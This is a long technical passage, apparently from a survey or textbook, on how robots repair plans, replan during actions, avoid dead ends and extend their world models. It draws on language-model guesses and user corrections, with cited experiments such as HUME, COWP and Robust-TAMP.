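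A comparison of three plan repair algorithms, SHOPFIXER, IPyHOPPER and REWRITE, used 50 rounds of tests, with one random disturbance per problem, in domains about satellites, planetary rovers and a factory that fills orders. On the satellite problems, SHOPFIXER and IPyHOPPER repaired every plan, but REWRITE repaired about 60% to 85%. In one case, an instrument lost its calibration after the satellite had calibrated it and pointed it at a target. The other two algorithms calibrated it again. REWRITE found no repair, because the domain's planning methods always put an observation between two calibrations.

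This strictness is unhelpful for a satellite camera, but it might be useful where engineers have written the methods to exclude sequences they consider dangerous, such as giving a patient a second dose after an interrupted first one. People who rely on a robot's report that "no repair exists" need to know which definition of repair the robot uses.

The algorithms also differ in how they detect steps that will fail. SHOPFIXER records which action supplies each condition that a later step needs, so it can quickly find the first step that a disturbance will cause to fail. IPyHOPPER simulates the rest of the plan, which takes less preparation and was often faster on easy problems but scaled worse. On the last rover problem, meant to be the largest, IPyHOPPER succeeded in 36% of the tests and SHOPFIXER in all of them. REWRITE was usually the slowest, though Zaidins and colleagues caution that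 its inventors had not yet tried to make it efficient.

### Replanning while the robot moves

Robots take time to act, and the need for a new plan often arises halfway through an action. Cashmore, Coles and colleagues (2019) show in *Replanning for Situated Robots* how this can make a planner fail. In a typical model, driving from A to B makes "robot at A" false at the start and "robot at B" true at the end. In between, neither is true, so the model gives the robot no location. If the planner takes this as the initial state, it can't find a first move, because every drive must start from a location.

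Their solution is to give the planner a timetable of upcoming events. If the robot will reach B in 6 seconds, the new problem includes the fact "robot at B", which becomes true after 6 seconds. The planner can then use that fact while the robot is still driving. The new problem also protects any conditions the current action needs until that action ends.

The timetable matters most when an opportunity is about to disappear. In another of their examples, someone has to fix a fuse by the light of the last match, which burns for 10 seconds. The attempt fails after 2 seconds. That leaves 8 seconds for planning and acting together:

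planning time + time to carry out the new plan ≤ 8 seconds

If a robot has 8 seconds to finish a task and planning takes 3 of them, the plan must take 5 seconds or less to carry out. A planner that ignores its own running time might spend those 3 seconds finding a 7-second plan, which would have met the deadline when planning started but no longer does.

Letting the current action finish is sometimes wasteful. Cashmore and colleagues describe a rover whose drill jams on the way to a rock. The rover no longer has a reason to go there, and finishing the drive would use time and battery. Unlike a ballistic launch, a drive can be changed after it begins, so they added "bail-out" actions, which end the current action early and bring the robot to a location in the planner's model. A separate program with a more detailed model, such as a path planner that has the rover's exact coordinates, proposes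 these actions, so the main planner can keep its simple map.

The time a bail-out takes depends on when it starts, because the robot keeps moving while the planner runs. Suppose the robot is driving from A to B, which are 8 metres apart, at 1 metre per second, and C is 3 metres to the side of the midpoint. If the robot turns towards C immediately, the drive to C takes 5 seconds. If it turns after 4 seconds, at the midpoint, the drive takes 3 seconds. If it turns after 8 seconds, at B, the drive takes 5 seconds again. The driving time falls and then rises, but the robot reaches C later each time, at 5, 7 and 13 seconds after leaving A.

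This holds generally if the path planner finds the quickest routes. If the robot could arrive sooner by turning later, the quickest route from its current position would already include staying on its present path and turning later. The main planner can therefore calculate the earliest possible arrival without trying every possible delay.

Cashmore and colleagues tested bail-out actions on a Turtlebot, a small wheeled robot, which made deliveries in an office and had to recharge when its battery ran low. They used 14 problems, each with four or five deliveries and deadlines of 3 to 25 minutes. With bail-out actions, the planner solved all 14. A version that had to let the robot finish its current drive solved only 2, because deadlines passed during the drive. But the researchers triggered replanning just after the first drive had begun, when the wait for it to finish is longest, so the usual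 benefit is probably smaller.

A simulated factory contest gave more mixed results. The robots could not interrupt their actions, and the test compared letting idle robots start on the new plan immediately with making them wait for the others. With three robots and deadlines, starting immediately cut the average time to reach the goal from 55 to 45 seconds on problems that both methods solved. But it solved only 14 of the 23 problems, while waiting solved 17, because its planning problems were larger.

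### Deciding if, when and where to revise a plan

A plan can need revision even when every action has worked. A robot arm tidying a kitchen may open a box and find a mug that was not in its initial description of the scene. *Deciding If, When, and Where to Replan for Robust Manipulation* (Vijayakumar, Ojha and colleagues, 2026) presents Robust-TAMP, a system for handling such discoveries. TAMP stands for task and motion planning, which combines the choice of actions with the choice of movements. In Robust-TAMP, a vision-language model writes plans and corrections, while fixed rules control how they enter the robot's work.

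The system looks for newly relevant objects after each completed group of actions, such as picking something up and putting it down. It asks the model for a correction only if the remaining plan does not already deal with the object and one of two conditions holds:

- The object matters to the task and is not yet where it should be.
- The object doesn't matter to the task but is blocking a place that the plan needs.

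A phone lying where the mugs should go meets the second condition, but a phone elsewhere on the table meets neither, so the robot continues with its plan.

While the model generates a correction, the robot continues with actions that don't involve the affected objects or places. For example, it can put groceries in the cupboard and leave the mugs until the plan includes moving the phone. Before accepting a correction, the system checks that it addresses every object that triggered it and uses only actions available to the robot. The system then puts urgent steps at the front of the remaining plan and less urgent ones later, otherwise keeping the old actions in order.

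Vijayakumar and colleagues tested the system on 14 simulated variants of a kitchen task and a grilling task, with 10 trials of each. It completed 92.1% of the trials when the prompt included worked examples of similar ordering problems, and 68.6% when it did not. On the grilling tasks, removing the examples reduced the success rate from 88% to 22%.

Four earlier systems did much worse with the same model, the same simulated robot and examples for the grilling tasks. Inner Monologue completed 45.0% of the trials, EPoG 28.6%, VLM-TAMP 18.6% and OWL-TAMP 14.3%. The comparison is a little unfair to EPoG because the version tested could not represent cooking. The success rates above are all from simulation, but Vijayakumar and colleagues also ran the system with a real arm and two overhead cameras in five settings, ranging from no surprises to discoveries that needed urgent action.

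They also removed or replaced parts of the system to measure what each contributed, using seven of the variants:

| Version | Kitchen success | Grill success |
|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 95.0% | 86.7% |
| No memory of objects out of view | 85.0% | 60.0% |
| Replans for every newly visible object | 95.0% | 76.7% |
| Rewrites the whole remaining plan | 75.0% | 56.7% |
| Always puts new steps first | 90.0% | 30.0% |
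| Always puts new steps last | 52.5% | 30.0% |
| Pauses while replanning | 92.5% | 66.7% |

Rewriting the whole remaining plan lowered the success rate by 20 percentage points in the kitchen and 30 at the grill. This is another reason to prefer repair when a language model does the planning, because the model may introduce errors each time it rewrites correct steps. Each version had only 40 kitchen trials and 30 grill trials, so differences of a few points mean little.

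The system also relies heavily on catching its own errors. It completed only 44 of the 140 trials without a recorded failure, recovered from at least one failure in another 85, and never finished the task in the remaining 11. The model's first judgment of whether a correction was urgent was right in only 58.8% of cases. After a discovery, the robot waited an average of 141 seconds for each correction, which is tolerable when tidying a kitchen but much too slow for anything like the burning match.

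### Dead ends

All these methods work only if a new plan exists. A *dead end* is a state from which no sequence of actions reaches the goal. The search robot, which cannot open doors, reaches a dead end if door1 shuts behind it in room1 and there is no other way out. It then cannot reach its goal, even if its monitor detects the problem immediately and its planner is excellent.

Replanning only after a failure is unsafe where dead ends exist, because the failure that triggers replanning may also remove every way to recover. Suppose a room's only door swings shut in one search out of ten, trapping the robot inside. A robot that assumes the door will stay open, and replans only after something goes wrong, enters every time. It has a 90% chance of getting out of one such room. If it searches 20 of them, the chance that it never gets trapped is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%.

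A more careful planner would check whether a plan would still exist if the door shut. It has to do this before the robot enters, while the robot can still choose not to. If door2 is open, a plan still exists because the robot can leave that way. If there is no door2, the robot should ask someone to wedge door1 open or let a person handle the room.

Such checks take a lot of computation. To show that a state is a dead end, a planner has to show that no plan exists from there, which in general is as hard as planning. A robot can't do this for every state it might reach, so designers have to pick out the actions that are hard to undo, such as passing through a self-closing door, going down a step or cooking a piece of meat. They also have to think of the events that could make those actions go wrong, which raises the qualification problem again.

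Cashmore and colleagues cautiously let the robot finish its current actions while the planner works, but not start any more from the old plan, because one of them might lead to a dead end. Robust-TAMP does start further actions if they involve different objects and places. This seems reasonable in the kitchen, where the robot can take groceries out of a cupboard again. It is riskier with irreversible actions, because the rule about shared objects and places doesn't check whether an action can be undone. Waiting can also be risky, as with the match, and a moving robot can't always stop safely while it plans.

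Zaidins and colleagues tried to choose disturbances that left every benchmark problem solvable but did not fully succeed, which shows how easily a disturbance can create a dead end. For instance, blocking the view between two points could cut off part of a rover's map. In the factory domain, they had to add an action that reset an order to its starting point, because some disturbances would otherwise have been impossible to repair. Designers of real robots can likewise give them a way to undo or restart what they have begun.

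It also helps if a robot can tell when it is stuck. On the rover problems, REWRITE nearly always proved that there was no repair of the kind it allows, while most of IPyHOPPER's failures were timeouts. After a timeout, the robot could be in a dead end or just need longer to plan, whereas such a proof lets it call for help at once.

When the goal is safety, a dead end is a state from which no plan can avoid harm. Uber's test car in Tempe reached such a state just over a second before impact, when it could no longer steer around the pedestrian. From then on, even a perfect new plan could at best have made the collision less severe. It would have helped to revise the plan earlier, while the system still predicted that she would stay out of the car's path.

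A dead end in the model may not be one in the world, for instance if the trapped robot has an arm that could push door1 open. The opposite error is more dangerous. If the robot can drive down a ramp but not up it, and the model wrongly allows both, the planner will find a way back that does not exist, and the check before setting off will pass.

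## Adding to the world model what its designers left out

If the world model lacks an object or action that the robot needs, such as a way to open doors, replanning cannot help until the model changes. People can correct the model, but the robot can also add to it while working. It can fill in gaps that its designers marked in advance, infer a change from its failed predictions, or query a foundation model for facts that are probably true. Foundation models offer the widest range of additions, but these are also the hardest to trust.

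### Goals about things the robot has not found yet

Designers can tell a planner which kinds of thing may turn up without knowing how many there are or where. Talamadupula and colleagues did this for their search robot with what they called an open-world quantified goal. The robot had to reach the end of a corridor by a deadline and, if possible, report injured people in rooms that were not yet in its model. The reporting goal had five parts:

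| Part | In the search robot's goal |
|---|---|
| Where to look | Every zone, such as a room |
| What to look for | A human |
| When a zone counts as finished | The robot has looked for a human there |
| What to assume about a find | The human is injured and in that zone |
| The goal that follows | Report the injured human, for a reward of 100 |

The planner can use only listed objects, so the system adds a placeholder person for every zone it knows about and assumes this person is injured. The planner can then make an ordinary plan to enter the zone, look around and report. The robot receives only the steps up to and including looking around. After the robot has looked, the system removes the placeholder's facts and goal, and the planner continues with whatever the robot found.

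The rooms were missing from the model too. Whenever the robot detected a doorway, the system added a door, a room behind it and a spot in the corridor outside, and joined them with paths. The system inferred the room, which the robot had not seen, from a rule that doorways lead to rooms. That rule is reasonable in an office corridor, but it would also add a room behind the door of a lift shaft.

Talamadupula and colleagues ran the robot 16 times past three rooms. The first room held a green box representing an injured person, the second held a blue box representing a healthy person, and the third was empty. The researchers varied the deadline, whether actions had a cost, whether a report earned the reward, and whether reporting was optional or compulsory. The robot entered the first room and reported the green box in 12 runs. In the other four, reporting was optional and earned nothing, so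 the planner left it out of the plan. The robot never reported the blue box.

With the shorter deadline, the robot had time for only one room. If reporting was compulsory, the planner found no plan, because the robot could not search the other rooms and still reach the end in time. If reporting was optional, the robot skipped those rooms and met the deadline. This is a good reason to make open-ended goals optional. But each combination of settings had only one run, so the experiment demonstrates the method but doesn't measure its reliability.

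The placeholders also make the planner optimistic, because it plans as if every room contained an injured person. Suppose finding someone earns 100 points and searching a room loses 30. The planner then calculates a gain of 100 − 30 = 70 for each room. If only one room in ten has someone in it, the average result is 0.1 × 100 − 30 = −20. Talamadupula and colleagues note that a planner could use this average instead if it knew the probabilities. Erring toward optimism seems right in a rescue, but it would be wasteful for a hotel robot looking for lost umbrellas.

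The main limitation is that designers still have to name the kinds of thing that may turn up. This robot can discover a person or a room, but not a gas leak. In *Open-World Reasoning for Service Robots* (2019), Jiang, Walker and colleagues let the user do some of the naming. When someone asks for an object the robot has never observed, their system adds a hypothetical one to the robot's knowledge and uses it in planning.

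### Learning from failed predictions

Placeholders don't help when a familiar action stops having its usual effect, for instance because the floor is wet. But the robot can learn from the mismatch between what it predicted and what happened. It tries small changes to its model and keeps the one that best explains its observations. *Learning to Operate in Open Worlds by Adapting Planning Models* (Piotrowski, Stern and colleagues, 2023) describes a planning agent that works this way. DARPA's SAIL-ON programme partly funded the work.

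After each attempt at a task, the agent simulates its plan in the model and compares the predicted states with the observed ones. It combines the differences into an inconsistency score:

*C* = Σᵢ *γ*ⁱ · ‖observedᵢ − predictedᵢ‖

Because *γ* is between 0 and 1, later differences count for less, which limits the effect of sensor noise. If the score exceeds a threshold, the agent concludes that its model is wrong and searches for a repair.

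Suppose a robot's model has it driving at 1 metre per second, but on a wet floor it manages only 0.8. After 1, 2 and 3 seconds it should be 1, 2 and 3 metres along the corridor, and it is actually at 0.8, 1.6 and 2.4. With *γ* = 0.9, the score is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.81 × 0.4 + 0.729 × 0.6, or about 0.94. The agent recalculates it for each candidate change:

| Change to the model | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.94 |
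| Battery capacity 10% lower | 0.94 |
| Speed 0.1 m/s lower | 0.47 |
| Speed 0.1 m/s lower, applied twice | 0 |

The agent keeps the last change and uses the slower speed in its next plan.

Piotrowski and colleagues tested their agent on CartPole, a standard simulated problem in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright for 200 steps. The model includes seven adjustable numbers, such as the pole's length, the cart's mass and the strength of gravity. At the seventh attempt, the researchers changed two of these numbers without telling the agent. The agent returned to its best performance in around 20 attempts. Performance dropped much more for the comparison agents, neural networks trained by trial and error. The planner has an advantage because it only has to correct the numbers that changed, while a network has to relearn its parameters.

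People can also read the repairs. One made the pole longer by 0.3, and another made gravity stronger by 1. Each repair changed one number, although both tests had changed two. These may have been intermediate steps, but they also show that different changes can explain the same few observations. If the robot on the wet floor lowers the speed in its model for the whole building, the model will fit the data but be wrong wherever the floor is dry.

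This kind of learning also requires something to go wrong first. Dropping a simulated pole 20 times does no harm, but letting a real robot fall down the stairs 20 times to learn that they are slippery would not be acceptable. And the search tries only the kinds of change its designers listed, so if the model has no term for gas, adjusting the existing numbers will not add one.

### Asking a language model

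A language model can suggest additions that no designer listed. *Robot Task Planning and Situation Handling in Open Worlds* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes COWP, an early system that does this by combining an ordinary PDDL planner with the language model GPT-3. If the robot is about to fill a cup with water and finds that the cup is dirty, COWP queries GPT-3 about whether filling it is still suitable. If the answer is no, COWP adds a precondition that the cup must not be dirty.

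The planner may then have no plan left, because the only cup is dirty. COWP then queries GPT-3 on whether each of the other available objects would be suitable to fill with water. If GPT-3's answer for a bowl is yes, COWP extends the filling action to bowls, and the robot serves the water in one. If several objects are suitable, COWP queries GPT-3 for the most suitable one.

To test this, the researchers asked crowd workers what might go wrong at a particular step of a household task. They collected 561 valid situations for six tasks, such as serving water and setting a table. The situations included a broken glass, a tap with no water and a locked kitchen door. *Integrating Action Knowledge and LLMs for Task Planning and Situation Handling* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) extended the collection to 1,085 situations and 12 tasks. In its simulation, each action had a 10% chance of encountering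 a situation, and six volunteers judged whether the resulting plans were acceptable.

| System | Tasks completed | Situations handled |
|---|---|---|
| COWP | 67.8% | 36.9% |
| ProgPrompt (a language model writes the plan as a program) | 61.8% | 30.1% |
| Method of Jiang and colleagues, with knowledge of half the objects | 55.1% | 17.3% |
| Inner Monologue | 54.0% | 22.1% |
| Closed-world planner | 44.3% | 0% |
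| Language model without feedback | 10.2% | 0% |

The second column is more informative. The closed-world planner could not handle any situations, yet it completed 44.3% of its tasks because often nothing went wrong. An eight-step plan has a 0.9⁸, or 43%, chance of encountering no situations.

COWP handled around 70% of the situations in table setting, where the robot could often replace a missing object with another. It handled only 18% in glass washing, where many of the problems were power cuts or dry taps. Adding to the model doesn't give a robot the skill to fix those.

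GPT-3 is far weaker than current models, so these success rates are mostly of historical interest. A more lasting weakness is that COWP writes the language model's answer into the action model without testing it. For example, GPT-3 suggested drinking water from a pan, which is possible but not what most people want. Performance fell when Ding and colleagues replaced "suitable" in the questions with "possible" or "recommended", so the robot's rules depended on one word. With an even weaker language model, COWP kept serving water in dirty cups.

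### Guesses that the robot has to check

A more recent system, HUME, treats a language model's suggestions as guesses and plans how to check them. *Hypothesis-driven Model Expansion under Uncertainty for Open-World Robot Planning* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) allows three kinds of guess: that an object exists in a certain place, that it has a certain attribute, or that an action has a certain effect. Each guess is marked true, false or unknown, and comes with the facts it would add to the model, any other guess it depends on, and the conditions under which the robot can check it.

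One of their tests was to serve a heated chicken burger on the coffee table. There was a chicken burger on the kitchen island and a fish burger in the fridge. The robot's map showed furniture and appliances but no food. HUME worked roughly as follows:

1. It translated the request into a logical goal, which requires an object that is a burger, is chicken, is hot and is on the coffee table.
2. It compared the goal with the model and found what was missing. The model contained no burger, no information about what is chicken, and no action that heats anything.
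3. The language model proposed a guess for each gap: there is a burger on the kitchen island, it is chicken, and the microwave heats what is inside it.
4. The planner made a plan that would reach the goal if the guesses were right, and included steps to check them.
5. The robot opened the microwave, drove to the island and found a burger, which confirmed the first guess. It picked up the burger and turned it in front of the camera, and a vision-language model judged from the images that it was chicken.
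6. HUME recorded this as a fact. The robot heated the burger, took it out and delivered it.

In another test, the robot had to find a zero-sugar drink. It took a can from the fridge, but the check showed it was the ordinary version. HUME marked the guess as false, and the language model suggested the kitchen island instead, where the robot found the right can. HUME also gives the language model a history of rejected guesses so it doesn't propose them again.

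The planner assumes that every check will succeed, and HUME replans if one fails, so the plan needs no branches and planning stays fast. To encourage early checks, HUME assigns a penalty of 10 to handling an object while a guess about it is unchecked, and 1 afterwards. So once the robot is holding the burger, the total penalty is lower if it checks whether the burger is chicken before putting it in the microwave. In one of the simulations, a round of guessing took 7.6 seconds and planning took another 0.25 seconds.

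Xiao and colleagues compared two planners, a PDDL planner and a language model that writes the plan itself. They ran each one three ways: without guesses, with guesses it treated as facts, and with guesses it had to check. HUME is the PDDL planner that has to check its guesses. The first simulation involved blocks and appliances whose effects the robot did not know, and the second involved household tasks in five houses. The last column comes from a real robot in a real home.

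| Planner | Guesses | Success with blocks | Success in simulated homes | Success in a real home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDDL | None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PDDL | Treated as facts | 42% | 65% | 27% |
| PDDL | Checked | 87% | 82% | 93% |
| Language model | None | 28% | 31% | 27% |
| Language model | Treated as facts | 36% | 49% | 27% |
| Language model | Checked | 69% | 57% | 87% |

The PDDL planner without guesses always failed because its model never contained the objects it needed. Checking helped both planners in every setting, and in the real home it mattered much more than the choice of planner.

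Each real-home figure comes from only 15 trials, so 93% is 14 successes and 27% is 4. Every task also included a decoy, such as the fish burger or a remote control without the required red button. Checking would make less difference in a home without decoys. The researchers also repeated failed movements until they worked and reset the scene by hand when the robot dropped something, so the figures measure the planning and checking rather than the whole robot.

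### When a false guess becomes a fact

The most serious risk of using foundation models this way is that they can add something plausible but false to the world model as a fact. The robot can then fail without detecting it. If the vision-language model misclassifies the fish burger as chicken, the robot heats it, serves it and records a success, which could be dangerous for someone with a fish allergy.

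This misreading was one of the failures Xiao and colleagues observed. They found that the way the robot grips an object affects what it can check. If it holds a burger from the side, its gripper can hide the front of the packaging, and if it holds a remote control from the bottom, the red button can be out of view. HUME uses fixed rules for gripping, so it does not choose the grip that would leave the most of the object visible.

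Checks can remove most false guesses and still leave the model unreliable over a long period. Suppose 20 of every 100 guesses are false, and the check accepts all the true ones and catches 18 of the false ones. Then 2 of the 82 accepted guesses are false, so the error rate drops from 20% to about 2.4%. But if the robot adds 20 accepted guesses to its model, the chance that at least one is false is about 39%. This calculation assumes that errors are independent, which may not be true in HUME's experiments because all parts of the system used the same language model, GPT-4.1.

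HUME also accepts some guesses without any check. The language model specifies what each check requires, and if it leaves that field empty, HUME treats the guess as true. A worked example in HUME's prompt leaves the field empty for the guess that a toaster toasts whatever is placed in it. This shortcut is sensible for a toaster, but it means the model that generates a guess also determines whether it gets tested.

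Even when a check succeeds, the rule it supports covers more cases than the robot tested. In a demonstration with an unfamiliar microwave, a robot guessed that one button added 10 seconds to the defrosting time. It pressed the button, saw the display rise by 5, corrected the rule and set the timer to 40 seconds without further checks. One press is good evidence of what a button does in that mode, but one successful push would be much weaker evidence for a rule such as "pushing opens doors", because the next door may be locked.

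Some checks change the robot's surroundings. Asked to turn off the living-room light, the real robot pressed one of two switches, went to look, found the light still on and tried the other. The first switch controlled the lights in another part of the home. Trying controls to see what they do is harmless with lights but not with the knobs of a gas cooker. Xiao and colleagues also acknowledge that a check can lead to a dead end, for instance if the robot goes through an unknown door that it can't reopen from the other side. HUME does not plan for this, because its planner accounts only for the outcome in which the check succeeds.

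HUME cannot weigh such risks by how likely a guess is to be wrong, because it treats a guess that is 95% likely and one that is 55% likely as equally unknown. Xiao and colleagues chose this design because foundation models do not yet give reliable probabilities for their guesses, and they accept that it makes the robot too optimistic when mistakes have serious consequences. *Tru-POMDP* (Tang, He and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a language model to generate a tree of hypotheses about the home and the user's wishes, assigns them probabilities, and updates those probabilities as the robot makes observations. This lets the planner weigh risks, provided the language model's initial guesses are not too far off.

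COWP adds preconditions, such as "the cup must not be dirty", which only rule plans out, and effects, such as "a bowl can hold drinking water", which make new plans possible. A false precondition will usually make the robot less useful, but a false effect may lead it to do something harmful. Designers could also, therefore, let a robot add restrictions fairly freely but require a check, or a person's approval, before it adds new options. There are exceptions, because a false rule against opening fire doors could be deadly.

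HUME looks for missing knowledge by comparing the goal with the model, so it can only find what the request names. A request for a chicken burger prompts a guess about chicken, but not about gas in the kitchen or a child behind the door, and checking guesses doesn't help with things that nobody guesses about. HUME is good at filling the gaps that stop a robot from finishing its task, but many of the gaps that matter for safety don't stop the robot from finishing.

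### Keeping track of the robot's own changes

A robot also has to record the changes it makes. The effects in the action model keep the planner's list of facts up to date, but they do not update the detailed 3D map that many robots also use to find objects and plan their movements. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (Quartey, 2026), a doctoral dissertation at Brown University, presents REALM, a system that updates such a map.

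The test gave the robot two consecutive instructions in a garden reconstructed from photographs. The first was to take a blue ball from under a table and leave it beside a potted conifer, and the second was to collect the ball and put it on the table. With the original map, the robot would look for the ball under the table, even though it had already moved the ball.

REALM represents the garden as about 6.1 million small coloured blobs, called Gaussians, and records which ones belong to the ball. This record must be accurate because every blob assigned to the ball moves with it. An earlier selection method assigned 724 blobs to the ball, including parts of the table and the ground, while the final method assigned 254. After a plan, REALM moves these blobs to where the plan puts the ball, uses new images to fill in the ground the ball had hidden, and runs a series of checks before accepting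 the new map.

On the second instruction, REALM found the ball 1.9 centimetres from its predicted position and 3.7 metres from where the ball had started. This shows that the updated map was consistent, but not that a real ball would have been there, because Quartey simulated the robot's movements and used an image-generation model to make new images with the ball where the plan had put it. If a real robot had dropped the ball on the way, images made like this would still have shown it in the planned position. Quartey notes that a robot in use would need fresh observations to correct such predictions, and REALM can take camera images in place of the generated ones.

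REALM also keeps every earlier version of the map, and in the test it could restore each one exactly. A similar history would be useful for a language model's guesses, because a robot may discover only days later that one of them was false. Going back to an old version would also discard the true facts the robot has learned since, so it would need to know which later additions relied on the false guess. HUME's record of which guesses depend on which others would help with this.

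## Updates from the people who use the robot

People who work with a robot often know things that neither its sensors nor a language model can supply. The operator of a search robot may hear over the radio that the fire alarm has unlatched every door in the building. If the operator can pass this on and the planner can use it, the robot can search rooms it would otherwise skip. But the robot then acts on a rule that no engineer has reviewed, and the operator may be mistaken or have left something out.

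### Four things a user can change

A user can change a fact, a goal, a constraint or the action model. A constraint rules out certain states or actions on the way to the goal, such as entering a room with a gas leak. Each kind of change can invalidate the current plan in a different way:

| Change | Example | The current plan becomes invalid if | It stays valid if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact | "Door1 is shut" | A remaining step needs door1 open | No remaining step depends on door1 |
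| Goal | "Search room2 as well" | It does not already search room2 | The user drops a goal instead |
| Constraint | "Stay out of room1" | It enters room1 | The user lifts a constraint instead |
| Action model | "You can no longer push doors" | It pushes a door | The user adds an action, or removes one that the plan doesn't use |

Replanning may be worthwhile even when the plan stays valid. If the user drops a goal, the robot may be doing unnecessary work. A new action may also let the robot reach a goal that was impossible before.

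Edits to an existing action need more care. Adding a precondition can invalidate any plan that uses the action, and removing an effect can invalidate any plan with a later step that relied on it. These edits also apply more widely than a changed fact, since "Door1 is shut" concerns one door, while a rule about pushing doors covers every door, including those the robot hasn't found yet.

SapaReplan, the planner on the search robot in the corridor, accepts updates during a run. In *Planning for Agents with Changing Goals*, Talamadupula, Schermerhorn and colleagues describe a scenario in which the robot is delivering medical supplies against a deadline when its commander remembers that people may be trapped in rooms along the way. The commander can send new objects, facts and goals, and can attach a reward to each goal. The planner must achieve each new goal unless the commander marks it as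 optional. This default is risky, as compulsory reporting was in the corridor tests, because one hasty request can leave the planner with no plan.

### From a spoken sentence to a new plan

The action model is the hardest of the four to change by speech. *Tell me when and why to do it!* (Cantrell, Talamadupula and colleagues, 2012) showed how to do this on a real robot. The robot could enter rooms through open doors, and it had a push action, but its model did not include entering a room by pushing open a closed door. In an evacuated building, the rooms with open doors are probably the ones that people have already left. Without a way to teach the robot, the operator would have to accept this limit or shut the system down and reprogram it.

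Instead, the operator tells the robot that if it is at a closed door and pushes it one metre, it will be in the room. The system processes the sentence in six steps:

1. A speech recogniser turns the sound into text.
2. A parser, trained on labelled phrases, splits the text into a precondition, an action and an effect.
3. The system works out what "it" and "the room" refer to. "It" must be the door, the only object mentioned so far. The operator has not mentioned a room before, but the system has a background rule that every door connects a room to a place outside it, so "the room" is the one behind the door.
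4. The dialogue software sends the three parts to the goal manager, which stores them and passes them to the planner.
5. The planner adds the new effect to its push action, restarts and searches for a plan from scratch.
6. The robot receives a new plan, in which it pushes the door and searches the room.

After the third step, the sentence has this form:

| Words | Role | Meaning in the model |
|---|---|---|
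| "you are at a closed door" | Precondition | Door *x* is closed and connects place *z* to room *y*, and the robot is at *z* |
| "you push it one meter" | Action | The robot pushes *x* by 1 metre |
| "you will be in the room" | Effect | The robot is in *y* |

Because *x*, *y* and *z* are variables, the robot can learn from one sentence how to get through any closed door. In the demonstration, a small wheeled robot used this knowledge to get into a room and look for a red box.

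The system handled some rewordings but not others. In one version, the system took "it" to mean the room. In another, a misplaced "uh" separated "closed" from "door", so the rule was no longer limited to closed doors. "Push it uh push it one meter" produced two pushes. Errors like these end up in the action model, where they can affect every later plan.

Cantrell and colleagues also ran a pilot with ten untrained people, who saw diagrams of a robot called Gogol and had to tell it how to get into rooms with closed doors. The system parsed seven of the ten instructions correctly, but only half included a recognisable precondition or effect, and nobody mentioned how far to push or when to stop. One person told the robot to push on every wall it finds, apparently doubting that it could detect doors. A robot could follow that instruction perfectly and still not finish its search in time.

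The researchers concluded that the system was unlikely to work with completely untrained users, but that rescue operators could learn what information it needs. Relying on trained users is reasonable for a rescue team, but less so for a nursing home, where residents and visitors will also talk to the robot.

### A valid plan with a person behind the door

Even a sentence that the system understands perfectly can be dangerous. In the PDDL of the corridor example, the taught rule looks like this:

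```
(:action push-through
   :parameters   (?h - spot ?r - room ?d - door)
   :precondition (and (robot-at ?h) (connects ?d ?h ?r) (not (open ?d)))
   :effect       (and (robot-at ?r) (not (robot-at ?h))))
```

Suppose door1 is shut when the robot sets off. The new rule gets the robot into room1, but to leave, it needs an open door, and in the model door1 is still shut. The planner therefore finds no plan that ends at hall-end. Cantrell and colleagues noted that pushing also opens the door, but they left this effect out because their example didn't need it. Here the operator has to add it, so the effect now includes (open ?d), and the planner finds a plan:

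| Step | Action | What must hold first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Move to outside-room1 | Robot at hall-start |
| 2 | Push through door1 | Robot at outside-room1, door1 shut |
| 3 | Search room1 | Robot in room1 |
| 4 | Leave room1 | Robot in room1, door1 open |
| 5 | Move to hall-end | Robot at outside-room1 |

Every precondition holds and the plan reaches the goal. But the robot is searching for injured people, and one of them may be lying against the door. The rule doesn't require the space behind the door to be clear, so the robot could push the door into that person.

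Execution monitoring can make this worse. If the person's body stops the door, a monitor like PLANEX repeats the push, as it would at the raised threshold, until a limit on force or the number of attempts stops the robot.

The operator noticed the missing effect quickly because the robot had no plan without it. The missing precondition is much harder to notice because the rule works until somebody is behind a door.

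The obvious remedy is to add the precondition, but its form matters because of the closed-world assumption. If the precondition is (not (person-behind ?d)) and nobody has checked the room, the planner treats "person behind the door" as false and the robot pushes. If it is (clear-behind ?d), the precondition stays false until a sensor or a person confirms that the space is clear, so the robot waits. The two conditions mean the same thing in ordinary English, and users can't be expected to know the difference, so the software that translates their speech should choose the cautious form. A formal check could also reject the original rule, but only if someone had already specified that doors must not hit people.

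### Correcting movements and half-finished tasks

Many corrections don't require a new action. A user may only want a robot arm to keep away from a vase, for example. Sharma, Sundaralingam and colleagues (2022), in *Correcting Robot Plans with Natural Language Feedback*, made this possible for a motion planner that looks for the movement with the lowest cost. A neural network turns the user's sentence and a camera image into an additional cost:

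new cost = task cost + base cost + cost from the correction

The task cost is the distance to the goal, and the base cost penalises collisions and movements beyond the arm's limits. On its own, the planner got stuck in 6.4% of the simulated problems. One spoken-style correction solved 81% of these, and a second raised the figure to 93%. When the researchers specified the whole task in words, the arm always followed instructions about speed and kept away from an object in 95% of cases, but it reached a place "behind" an object in only 20%.

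With this method, "stay away from the vase" is a strong preference, not a strict constraint. Suppose the direct path costs 5, a detour costs 9, and the correction adds 3 to the cost of the direct path. The robot still takes the direct path, which now costs 8. That may be acceptable for a vase, but a rule that protects people should exclude the path.

People also change their minds after the robot has started. In *Do this instead*, Thierauf, Thielstrom and colleagues (2022) built a system that listens for words such as "actually", "sorry" and "no". If a user sends the robot to fetch a block from the Alpha desk and then adds "actually, use the Beta desk", the system stops the robot, changes the location and keeps the rest of the instruction.

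Corrections are harder once the robot has changed something. In one demonstration, a robot arm was preparing a meal of soda, fries and chicken when the user asked for peaches, cereal and milk instead. The soda was already on the plate. The system compared the current facts with the new goal, had the arm take the soda off, and then started on the new meal.

To test whether people interpret corrections as the system does, the researchers gave 30 people 36 questions each. Their answers matched the system's in 997 of 1,080 cases, or 92%. Agreement was lower, at 79%, for relative movements, such as "move up instead" after "move down". The method also assumes that the robot can reverse what it has done. Thierauf and colleagues acknowledge that the robot can't un-break something, and withdrawing the instruction to push a door doesn't undo a push the robot has already made.

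### Teaching by demonstration

Users can also show the robot an action instead of describing it. In *iRoPro* (Liang, Pellier and colleagues, 2021), the user guides a robot's arm through a movement, and the system compares the facts before and after. It takes the facts that were true only before as preconditions and the changes as effects, which the user can then edit on a screen.

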